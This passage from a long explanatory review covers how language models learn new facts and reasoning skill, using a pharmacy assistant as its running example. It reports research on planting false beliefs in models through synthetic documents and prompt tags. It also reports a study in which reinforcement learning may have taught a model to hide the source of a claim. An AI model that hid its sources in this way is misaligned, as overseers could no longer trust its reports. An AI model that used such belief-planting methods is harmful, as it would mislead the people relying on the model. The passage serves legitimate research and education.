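3. Let the remaining layers continue as usual and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The copied numbers come from the same model and the same question, so they add no outside information. If the answer becomes right, the model already had what it needed, but in a layer where the rest of the computation couldn't use it. These are the percentages of chained biomedical questions that three models answered correctly:

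| Model | No help | Prompt to reason step by step | Copying from an unrelated fact | Copying to the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

The last column is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the most effective layer after seeing which copies produced right answers. This is only possible when the answer is already known. Trying many layers also makes a right answer by chance more likely, but copying numbers from an unrelated fact helped much less, so chance probably isn't the main explanation.

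Copying worked best from early or late layers into middle ones. Dai and colleagues therefore propose that fine-tuning stores new facts where the model can recall them directly, but that reasoning over several steps happens in the middle layers, which don't read from there. It is easy to see why late storage would hinder this reasoning, because by the time the model has looked up the first fact, it has passed the layers that would look up the second. It is less clear why copying from early layers also works.

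The researchers also followed two facts through training. Copying didn't help until the model had memorised a fact. It then worked for some pairs of layers, and the range of working pairs grew as training continued. For one fact, the range grew until the model could answer without copying, but for the other it stopped growing before that point. This is probably because once a model can recite a fact, the training loss is almost zero and the weights hardly change.

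This suggested a new training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation. It adds a penalty that keeps pulling the middle layer towards the late one:

loss = −log p(right answer) + λ × |m − s|² / |s|²

Here m is the list of the model's internal numbers at the name, taken halfway through the layers, s is the same kind of list taken three-quarters of the way through, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If s were (3, 4) and m were (3, 2), the penalty would be 4/25 = 0.16 at λ = 1. Training treats s as fixed, so only m changes. The method doesn't require chained questions in the training data or copying when the model runs.

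It nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two small Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about a fifth in two small Llama 3.2 models, without reducing recall. This result supports the explanation but doesn't solve the practical problem. If the Qwen models started near the 8 and 11 percent accuracy in the table, they would still get about four in five questions wrong.

The results in the step-by-step column are more encouraging for a pharmacy. Dai and colleagues emphasise that prompting did worse than copying, but its benefit grew quickly with model size, and in the largest model it gave about 70 percent of the improvement that copying did. Once a model has written the first fact into the text, it can use it to look up the second. But on questions about what two facts have in common, the prompt cut the largest model's accuracy from 77.4 to 39.8 percent.

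### Predicting which knowledge will support new learning

Some of a model's existing facts are also easier to build on than others. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by attaching arbitrary labels to things that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in. They assigned each continent a random animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then trained a model on facts about various places, such as that the emblem of Paris in an imaginary novel shows a crab, without mentioning continents. Finally, they asked the model for the emblem of Munich, which was not in the training data.

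The model can't have learned Munich's emblem from pretraining text, so it can answer reliably only if it learned in training to associate the animals with continents rather than with each place separately.

Before training, the researchers measured how easily a linear probe could read the original relation. They recorded the model's activations at each place name, reduced them to 16 values, and fitted the probe to predict the continent. They scored the probe only on places they had not used to fit it.

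They did this for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Within each model, the probe's accuracy before training correlated strongly with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new cases, at r = 0.87 to 0.92 (1 is a perfect linear relationship). The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the number of answers and training examples, how common the names were in pretraining text, and how well the model could state the original facts. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories made almost no difference in the one model they tested this on.

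How well a model could state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. A model might therefore complete "Munich is located in" correctly every time and still fail to extend the emblem to Munich. Mehri and Schütze call such facts inert, and call facts that support new learning active.

The models' errors were further evidence of this. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5 percent of the fine-tuned models' mistakes, compared with 8.8 percent when the researchers shuffled the mistakes. The original model's top three answers accounted for 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling. Most mistakes had some other explanation.

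The strong correlation is less surprising given that the probe and the fine-tuning both learn to sort names into groups from the same training names and the same pretrained model, so they should often succeed and fail together. The study also didn't change how readable any relation was, so it can't show that readability causes the better results. The probe could still be useful for predicting how well fine-tuning will work, because fitting a probe takes much less compute than fine-tuning a model.

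For example, the pharmacy might introduce a new storage colour for each class of drug and train the assistant on half of the drugs. If a probe can read a drug's class from its name before training, the assistant will probably get the colours of the other half right. Otherwise, the staff should train it on every drug. This forecast doesn't help with doses that follow no pattern, because the assistant can't work out the remaining doses from the ones it was taught.

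### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The training examples described so far were mostly single sentences or short questions and answers. In pretraining data, an important fact appears in many settings, such as news reports, textbooks and arguments, and as an unstated assumption in texts about something else. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this by training a model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

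Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following procedure to teach facts to Llama 3.3 70B:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background, reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then specific ideas for each type, and then write the documents.
3. Have the model criticise and revise each document once. (A second round didn't help.)
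4. Put the same short marker at the start of every document, and leave the marker itself out of the training loss.
5. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
6. Train an adapter to predict every next token, as in pretraining.

The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so one claim needed about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost around $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5 or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

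A model that trains only on documents about one subject starts mentioning that subject where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false claim about the ALS drug Relyvrio brought up the drug when asked a general question about careers in health policy. Steps 4 and 5 reduce this side effect. The model learns to raise the subject mainly when the marker is present, but still treats the claim as true when the marker is absent. The final models mentioned the subject only somewhat more often than the original model did.

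Slocum and colleagues taught models mostly false claims. AI safety researchers sometimes want a model to accept something untrue, such as to see how it would behave in a situation they can't stage. False claims also make the results easier to interpret, because an answer based on a false claim is unlikely to come from pretraining.

### Testing belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how closely a taught claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They tested three aspects of belief depth, using claims such as "cakes bake best at 450 °F" (the usual temperature is 350 °F).

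Their tests of generality check whether the model uses the claim when the prompt doesn't mention it. They asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on synthetic documents used most claims consistently in all three kinds of task, even though a coding request looks nothing like a news article.

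To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text based on the taught claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Most of the taught claims survived. Letting Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, reason for up to 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect on whether it found the error.

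This robustness is dangerous for a pharmacy because if a wrong dose gets into the documents, the assistant may defend it by citing other details it learned from them, as the models in these debates did. A pharmacist should check the description in step 1 and a sample of the finished documents. Making the people and institutions in the documents look more or less credible had little effect, so an unreliable-looking source won't protect the model from an error.

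In the last set of tests, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's internal activations to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied them to the taught claims. The probes generally classified the taught version as true and the original fact as false. In a stricter test, the researchers searched for any direction that separated false taught claims from true statements, including true ones taught in the same way. They found one for most claims, but not for any of the claims about events after the model's training data ended, or for three of the five about earlier events. The model doesn't necessarily treat a claim as false when the probe can detect it, because synthetic documents also differ from ordinary text in style.

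The method works worst on claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. A model taught this claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted the method's success well, with r² close to 0.6 on most tests.

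Conflicting behaviour like this makes it hard to say what the model "believes". The post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that models have various belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs that can be checked. On that view, developers should test the specific behaviour they care about rather than rely on an overall score.

New drug approvals and revised age limits are plausible claims about recent events, so they should be among the easiest to teach. But the evidence for very recent events is weaker than it looks, because the researchers taught the model that surprising real events hadn't happened, and the model often favoured those false versions before it was taught them.

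### Knowledge editing

Knowledge editing changes a fact by calculating new values for particular weights, without ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, which treats part of the network as a memory that links a subject to an answer. To change a baking temperature, AlphaEdit links the model's internal numbers at the end of the subject, "the optimal temperature for cake baking", to 450 instead of 350.

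The editing method AlphaEdit did badly on all the main tests. It often changed one consequence of a claim and left the others alone, and editing many wordings of the same claim did not consistently help. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because editing works best on short statements with a clear subject and answer, and the researchers had to break several paragraphs into such statements. Short statements like "the amendment passed by 52 to 48" lost their connection to the rest of the story, and longer ones had an unclear subject.

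Simple edits don't teach a model to use a fact either. Dai and colleagues point to two earlier benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, in which models could recall an edited fact but failed to apply it in multi-step questions. Editing might suit a pharmacy that needs to correct one isolated number, but it is a poor way to add a new minimum age for a drug, which affects many other answers.

### Putting the claim in the prompt

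Slocum and colleagues also had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the best one. Models given these prompts applied the claim in related tasks, often as well as models trained on documents, but frequently abandoned it when challenged. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. A pharmacy assistant shouldn't drop a correct dose from an official entry because a patient insists on another, but it should be able to reconsider an entry that is wrong.

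In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to combine the two methods. They trained one model on documents about many false facts, and put the matching fact in a special tag before each document. They wanted the model to treat any fact in the tag as its own knowledge, even if the fact wasn't in its training data, so that researchers wouldn't need a new training run for each fact.

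An answer counted as a success only if it followed the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions about new facts, Qwen3 8B's success rate rose from 9 percent before training to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. These new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and success rates were lower on facts from two public datasets.

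The model was still more likely to abandon a taught fact under pressure than one trained on documents about a single fact, but it remained much better at telling real things from invented ones. Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning weakens that ability, which would be a serious problem for a pharmacy.

The researchers also read the model's middle layers with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates internal numbers into the words they make more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared strongly when it processed a false fact in the tag. In the trained model, they appeared no more strongly for false facts than for true ones.

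Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to penalise any mention of the tag. This raised the success rate further, but they acknowledge that the model may simply have learned not to reveal its source. A hospital would want the model to state its source, and the original model nearly always did, attributing the fact to the prompt.

### Why varied documents work better than repetition

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing only the number of different prompts used to generate them. The least varied set only paraphrased the original description. Variety made little difference to direct questions about the claim but a large difference to tasks that depended on it indirectly, so a developer who tested only recall would have concluded that paraphrases were good enough.

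This fits the other findings. A paraphrase usually keeps the same cue and the same answer, so the model practices something it can already do, and once recall is nearly perfect, little loss remains to drive further change. A document about bakery budgets or oven repairs provides a different cue, and the model can predict the text well only by using the fact.

Part of the explanation is probably that the documents contain the conclusions the tests look for, since the description in step 1 includes consequences on purpose. To that extent, the model has more to recite but is no better at reasoning. This explains the results on the coding tasks and rough estimates less well, because they require the model to use the fact in ways that no document is likely to have spelled out. For a pharmacy, it may not matter much whether the model is reciting or reasoning, as long as the documents cover the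 situations that staff will actually meet.

The same approach works for a small collection of real documents. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) calls it synthetic continued pretraining. The EntiGraph method lists the people, things and ideas in a document, then has a language model write about the relationships between them. From an article on dentistry, for example, it produces a passage on how fluoride affects enamel. The source collection was 10,000 times smaller than the smallest that recent projects had used to adapt a model to a field. The model learned the collection's contents from the larger synthetic version, but not from repeated training on the original documents.

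In a related method, a model proposes several ways to study a document, then writes new text using each one. Training on this text raised accuracy on a set of short factual questions to 66 percent, compared with 16 percent after training on the source documents.

The pharmacy could use drug labels in the same way, with passages on how each new drug relates to kidney function, to pregnancy and to the drugs that patients commonly take with it. It may not need 40,000 documents for each fact. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually began to learn a claim from between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and that repeating a smaller set worked about as well for plausible claims when the total amount of training stayed the same. They also got good results from synthetic conversations if the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words.

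### Checks to run after adding facts

The earlier tests, on older drugs and on invented ones, show whether the training damaged what the assistant already knew. The following checks test whether it can use what it learned, using the example of the narcolepsy drug pitolisant, whose minimum age fell from 18 to 6.

| Check | Example | Likely problem if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the question | Which narcolepsy drugs can an eight-year-old take? | The training text gave the fact in only one order |
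| Combine it with another fact | Can an eight-year-old take Wakix? (a brand name for pitolisant) | The assistant can recall the facts separately but not together |
| Set a task that depends on it | Write a form that rejects patients who are too young for their narcolepsy drug | The training documents were too similar |
| Challenge a right answer | Are you sure? I thought it was only for adults. | The new fact has not displaced the old one |
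| Ask about something else | What helps with jet lag? | The assistant brings up pitolisant where it doesn't belong |

The staff should also run each check before training, to rule out lucky guesses. They should then repeat every failed question with the official entry in the prompt. If the assistant still fails, the problem is its reasoning, and more documents about the drug won't help. If it succeeds, the problem is recalling the fact, and the staff can either improve the training text or have the assistant look up the entry every time.

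For questions that combine facts, the staff should first confirm that the assistant can recall each fact separately, then compare its direct answers with its answers when it reasons step by step. Some of the challenges should correct a real mistake in the assistant's answer, because an assistant that never backs down would pass the fourth check and still be dangerous. As with the dosing problems, the test questions have to stay out of the training data, even when the assistant fails them.

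## Adding reasoning skill by reinforcement learning

A model can know every rule a problem needs and still get the problem wrong, as the pharmacy assistant may be doing with its multi-step dosing problems. Developers often address such failures with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which usually raises scores, sometimes by a lot. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new reasoning ability or makes it use its existing ability more reliably. In mathematics, most of the direct evidence supports the second view. Results from harder problems, longer training and tool-using agents are more mixed.

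### Rewards for checkable answers

For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it runs a set of tests. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe this as an outcome-level reward, a single score given at the end of the answer with none for the steps before it. A model that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning therefore receives the full reward.

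A common method, GRPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight.
2. The program scores each answer 1 or 0.
3. The method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

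If one of the eight answers is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so the rare success has a large effect. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. The reward also contributes nothing if all eight are right.

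They also give the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers. For eight independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

This is about 99 percent for a problem the model solves half the time, 22 percent for one it solves 3 percent of the time, and under 1 percent for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. The model therefore learns almost nothing directly from the hardest problems, but they can still become solvable because practice on other problems may help.

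### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with a success rate of p per attempt, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 3 percent chance per attempt, 64 independent attempts give 1 − 0.97⁶⁴, or about 86 percent.

Researchers compare a model before and after training by counting the problems it solves at least once in a given number of attempts. Suppose a base model has a 3 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while the trained model always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 3 and the trained model solves 70. The two are about equal at 40 attempts, and with 64 the base model solves about 86 while the trained model still solves 70. Training has made this model far more useful, but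 it has also reduced the number of problems the model can ever solve from 100 to 70.

An answer counts as a success even if the model guessed it. Someone choosing at random among 20 plausible doses would hit the right one within 64 attempts 96 percent of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore checked the models' reasoning by hand on the hardest problems they had solved, as reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. Guessing is a smaller worry in programming, where it's very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

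Pass@k is informative only when k is a number of attempts someone could realistically run. Even then, failing every attempt doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row put the success rate below about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so the model could still succeed once in a thousand attempts on average.

A high pass@k is also useful only if a person or program can recognise the right answer among the k. If a model gives a pharmacist 64 different doses, knowing that one of them is probably correct doesn't help the pharmacist choose.

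### The case that training mostly elicits

Yue and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model could solve about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models had no worked examples in their prompts, so the results probably understate what they could do.

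Yue and colleagues also found that the base models assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that the training makes a model more likely to sample good solutions but doesn't create new ones, and that the base model limits the trained model's reasoning ability.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 GSM8K problems that a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before training, when it always chose its most probable next token, and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once.

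This result is clear, but the problems were fairly easy. The original model already solved them in 23.5 percent of single attempts, so at least one of 64 attempts was almost certain to succeed. The result is weak evidence about problems that the original model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

Du and colleagues also examined a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size, using a sparse autoencoder trained on copies of the model from every stage of the run. The features that grew most represented things like step breaks and the marks around a final answer. Early in training, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 17.5 percent. Steering the original model along those features raised it to 19.2 percent without any training. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored. Much of the early gain was therefore in presenting answers that the model could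 already work out.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on school arithmetic. Across 13 saved copies from the training run, the model's internal representation of reasoning errors stayed flat, and the only detectable change was concentrated at the final answer. Both studies used very small models, which may have had little capacity to learn anything harder.

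### Borrowing a few of the trained model's words

If training only makes good solutions more likely, changing how the base model picks its words should give the same benefit. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried several ways of doing this with Qwen3 4B on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's single-attempt score from 10.0 to 19.3 percent.

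In their main experiment, both models read the same unfinished answer before each new token. If their most probable next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's. Otherwise they drew a token from the base model. The trained model chose about 4 percent of the tokens, and the score was 18.4 percent, which recovers 90.5 percent of the gain, with an uncertainty range of 77 to 109 percent.

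Every one of these mixed answers began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When the researchers made the base model start with that word and write the rest itself, it scored 13.2 percent, recovering 35 percent of the gain. This is a striking effect for one non-mathematical word, though its exact size is uncertain. Starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6 percent.

The later words mattered more than the opening. With the same opening, the trained model's later choices added 5.2 points. Using the base model's most probable token where the two models' choices differed gave less than a third of that benefit.

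| What chose the words | Solved with one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with its own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model writes "Wait" about six times per answer, often just before checking a step, while the base model hardly uses the word. Imitating this habit with a rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas cut the base model's score to 4.5 percent, because the word is useful only when there is something to check.

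### Why sharpening was not enough

Many researchers describe this kind of training as "sharpening", which in its simplest form means that training exaggerates the base model's own preferences. Zhang and colleagues tested that directly with power sampling, which aims to draw answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. It raised the score slightly on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, from 71.1 to 73.5 percent. On the two years of AIME problems they tested, it gave no consistent gain over always taking the most probable token.

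For example, suppose a base model takes a wrong approach to a problem 60 percent of the time, the right one 30 percent and some other one 10 percent. Sharpening these probabilities by raising them to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 94, 6 and 0.1 percent. The right approach becomes five times rarer because the most likely approach was wrong. A reward changes the probabilities according to which approach works, so it can make the right one the most likely.

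The sampling method may have caused part of the failure. With power sampling, the share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12 to 22 percent, and more of them ended in repetition.

The simple version of the claim is wrong, at least for hard problems, because the base model's own confidence doesn't pick out the right solutions. A weaker version could still be true, in which training uses the reward to select among solutions the base model could already have written. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't show that training created solutions unavailable to the base model.

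The 4 percent figure also understates the change. The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model chose roughly 250 of them, and it had to read the whole draft each time. Each choice changed what the base model wrote next.

The experiment also complicates the pass@k evidence. At 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61 percent of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the mixture solved 67.5 percent. Its lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, though its lead over the base model falls just short. The trained model had apparently learned useful choices that didn't raise its own pass@256, perhaps because its answers had become too alike.

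### Harder problems and longer training

The strongest results against new ability come from mathematics, where the base models were already good. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, argue that this explains much of the disagreement. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems of different difficulty and measured pass@128 on three tests:

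| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems produced no reliable improvement over the starting model, but it avoided most of the loss in performance. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on the hard problems for four times as long, pass@128 rose steadily on problems that the starting model had never solved, but the overall score fell because the model lost the ability to solve easier ones.

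The starting model probably failed some of those "never solved" problems by chance and might have solved them in another 128 attempts. Chance can't fully explain the improvement on them, because training on the full set of problems gave no comparable improvement.

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest why hard problems are slow to learn. They compared publicly released models and found that reinforcement learning had changed the models' internal features much less than supervised fine-tuning had. A model that stays so close to its starting point will improve first on problems its existing features already suit. (The released models differed in their data and amount of training, so the contrast may owe something to that.)

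Longer training does seem to add some reasoning skill. Du and colleagues continued one of their runs for 2,000 more steps, and accuracy judged without regard to format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that in ProRL, a project on prolonged training, the model kept learning to solve more problems on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others. The survey suggests that apparently conflicting results often reflect how well the base model already suited the task.

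### Giving the model a way in

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, it gets no signal to learn from, but a hint might produce the first success. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes a test on 98 mathematics problems that a model had never solved. The researchers took a verified solution to each problem, extracted the essential operations and how they fit together, and put this outline in the prompt. The model then solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9 percent. Evidently, it could carry out most of the steps once it had a plan. But each plan gave away a large part of the solution, so the test doesn't show that the model could have found the solutions alone.

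Cai and colleagues built a curriculum on the same idea. In each of three rounds, they let the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to solve each one. They picked 20 to 43 problems that the model solved rarely or never, had a teacher model write solutions, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions. Then they ran ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of problems, chosen so that the model could sometimes solve enough of them.

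Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. If the numbers are sound, this is the clearest gain at a large number of attempts in these mathematics studies.

The size of the gain is open to doubt, partly because some of the starting scores look far too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3 8B solved 20.3 percent of MATH-500 with one attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76 percent for the base version of that model. If the setup was cutting answers short or failing to read them, some of the improvement may have come from fixing that. Cai and colleagues' counts of individual problems also don't match their percentages. For one Qwen2.5 model, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the reported count is 86.

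The design also can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of reinforcement learning. The researchers compared the starting model, ordinary reinforcement learning and the full curriculum, but not a model trained on the teacher's solutions alone. With only sixty to about a hundred per model, the solutions probably taught little mathematics directly, but they may have taught a better way of working.

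### Tool-using agents and combined skills

An agent that can search has to combine skills in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, it must first look up the director, then use that name in a second search. Repeating the first search won't help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes pass@(k,T), which is pass@k with at most T rounds of tool use in each attempt.

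They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 200 questions, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of scripted searches that led to the right answer. They then gave each version 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt, at 100 new questions that needed chained searches:

| Model | Solved | Gained over the starting model | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77 | – | – |
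| Reinforcement learning | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Imitation | 73 | 3 | 7 |

With one attempt, the starting model scored slightly higher than the one trained by reinforcement learning (36.3 versus 33.5 percent). The trained model led only with more attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent new capabilities.

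Six questions are weak evidence for that claim. If the training had made no difference and gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 percent of the time. On a mathematics test unrelated to the training, the same model gained three problems and lost three, which gives an idea of the noise. There is stronger evidence for a difference between reinforcement learning and imitation. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

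Zhai and colleagues also describe a mechanism close to elicitation. They found that reinforcement learning shifted the agent towards search strategies it already used, and mainly improved its reasoning about what it had found. Imitation replaced those strategies with a narrow set, producing about 15 different search sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the starting model.

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) describes larger agents that search document collections. The researchers trained one version to write biomedical reports. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the best of two reports scored higher than the best of 16 from the starting model. They trained another version on questions that require finding one item that meets many conditions. It solved, at least some of the time, 37.2 percent of the questions that the starting model had failed 16 times.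 The researchers had left those questions out of the training, so practice on other questions must have helped.

They present this as evidence of new ability, but 16 attempts is a small number. A model with a 5 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will fail all 16 attempts 44 percent of the time. In the mathematics studies, the base models often caught up only after many more than 16 attempts. The gains are real and useful, but they could still be what Yue and colleagues describe.

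These agent studies are the best evidence here on combining skills, and they suggest why the two sides misunderstand each other. Suppose a task takes 1,000 correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each one right 99 percent of the time will finish about one attempt in 23,000. At 99.9 percent, it will finish more than one in three. The model could already make each decision correctly, so in one sense the training only elicited existing abilities. But before training, no realistic number of attempts would have completed the task, so the training created a capability under Li and Liu's definition, which depends on a realistic budget.

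### Copying from a stronger model

Distillation trains a model to reproduce answers written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, could extend the range of problems a model solves even when it is allowed many attempts at each. This fits Li and Liu's point that the source of the training answers matters more than the method.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) argues that a teacher's solutions widen the range of problems a student model can solve by giving it new knowledge rather than new patterns of reasoning. On this view, comparing distillation with reinforcement learning is unfair, because reinforcement learning can use only what the model already has. If the solutions help because they state facts or rules that the student lacks, a developer might get the same benefit by supplying those facts or rules directly.

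Copying also has drawbacks. The model in Zhai and colleagues' experiment imitated scripted searches, not a stronger model's, but its results show how badly training on a narrow set of examples can go wrong. *KARL* reports a related problem. The researchers trained two specialist agents by reinforcement learning, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the specialists' work. On the kinds of task it had trained on, the copy's score rose from 69.1 to 75.3 when it could combine several attempts. On other tasks its score hardly changed, from 59.4 to 59.6, while the agent trained directly by reinforcement learning improved on both kinds of task.

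It therefore makes sense to use a few worked solutions first where the model never succeeds, then reinforcement learning once it sometimes does. Cai and colleagues roughly followed this order.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Leading developers train their models partly by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and in 2026 such models proved conjectures that had been open for decades. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, found with the company's model Claude. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, which Scott Aaronson discusses in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026).

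No training text contained these proofs, so the models can't have memorized them. If the base model limits what reinforcement learning can bring out, that limit is evidently very high for the largest models.

The proofs don't show which stage of training supplied the ability. The finished systems combine pretraining, any worked solutions used in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and heavy computation while producing the proof. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach for much of the work. To separate these effects, someone would have to give the base model and each later version the same tools, guidance and number of attempts, and see which version could first produce the proof. Even then, a base model's failure would be hard to interpret, since a long proof is the extreme case of a task with thousands of decisions in a row.

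### The dosing problems

The assistant solves 10 of the pharmacy's 100 dosing problems with one attempt at each. It might always solve the same 10 and never the others, in which case it would still solve only 10 with 64 attempts at each problem. Or it might have a 10 percent chance on every problem, in which case 64 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. The staff should therefore start by sampling 64 answers to each problem to see which is closer to the truth.

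Doses are easy to guess, so each answer should also state the intermediate results, such as the weight-based dose before the kidney adjustment, and a pharmacist should read the working for problems the assistant solves only once or twice. The staff should also count correct answers that the marking program rejected for their format, since a better prompt may fix the format without any training.

What to do next depends on how often the assistant succeeds:

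- **Often, but not reliably.** Reinforcement learning should work well, since most groups of attempts will contain both right and wrong answers.
- **Rarely.** Reinforcement learning can still work, but it needs larger groups or more time. Training mostly on easy problems would probably not help with these.
- **Never.** The staff should try again with the relevant dosing rule in the prompt. If that works, the assistant should look the rule up each time. If it doesn't, the assistant may need worked solutions from a pharmacist or a stronger model before reinforcement learning can do anything.

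In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) similarly advises that if a run's success rate isn't changing, the first thing to check is whether the model is capable of the task.

The staff would need thousands of new problems, which a program could generate by varying the patient's weight, age and kidney function. The program should mark the intermediate results as well as the dose, so that a correct dose reached through wrong steps gets a lower reward. But a program that can mark a dose can usually calculate it too. It may be better to let the assistant call that program and use reinforcement learning only for the parts that no formula covers, such as finding the right weight in a patient's notes and choosing which rule applies.

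Pass@64 is only for diagnosing the assistant. A patient gets one dose, so the staff should judge the trained assistant by its first answer. They should report results on easy and hard problems separately, because the average could stay the same if the assistant learned to adjust for kidney failure but started making mistakes in routine weight calculations.

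## Unintended patterns that a fine-tuning dataset teaches

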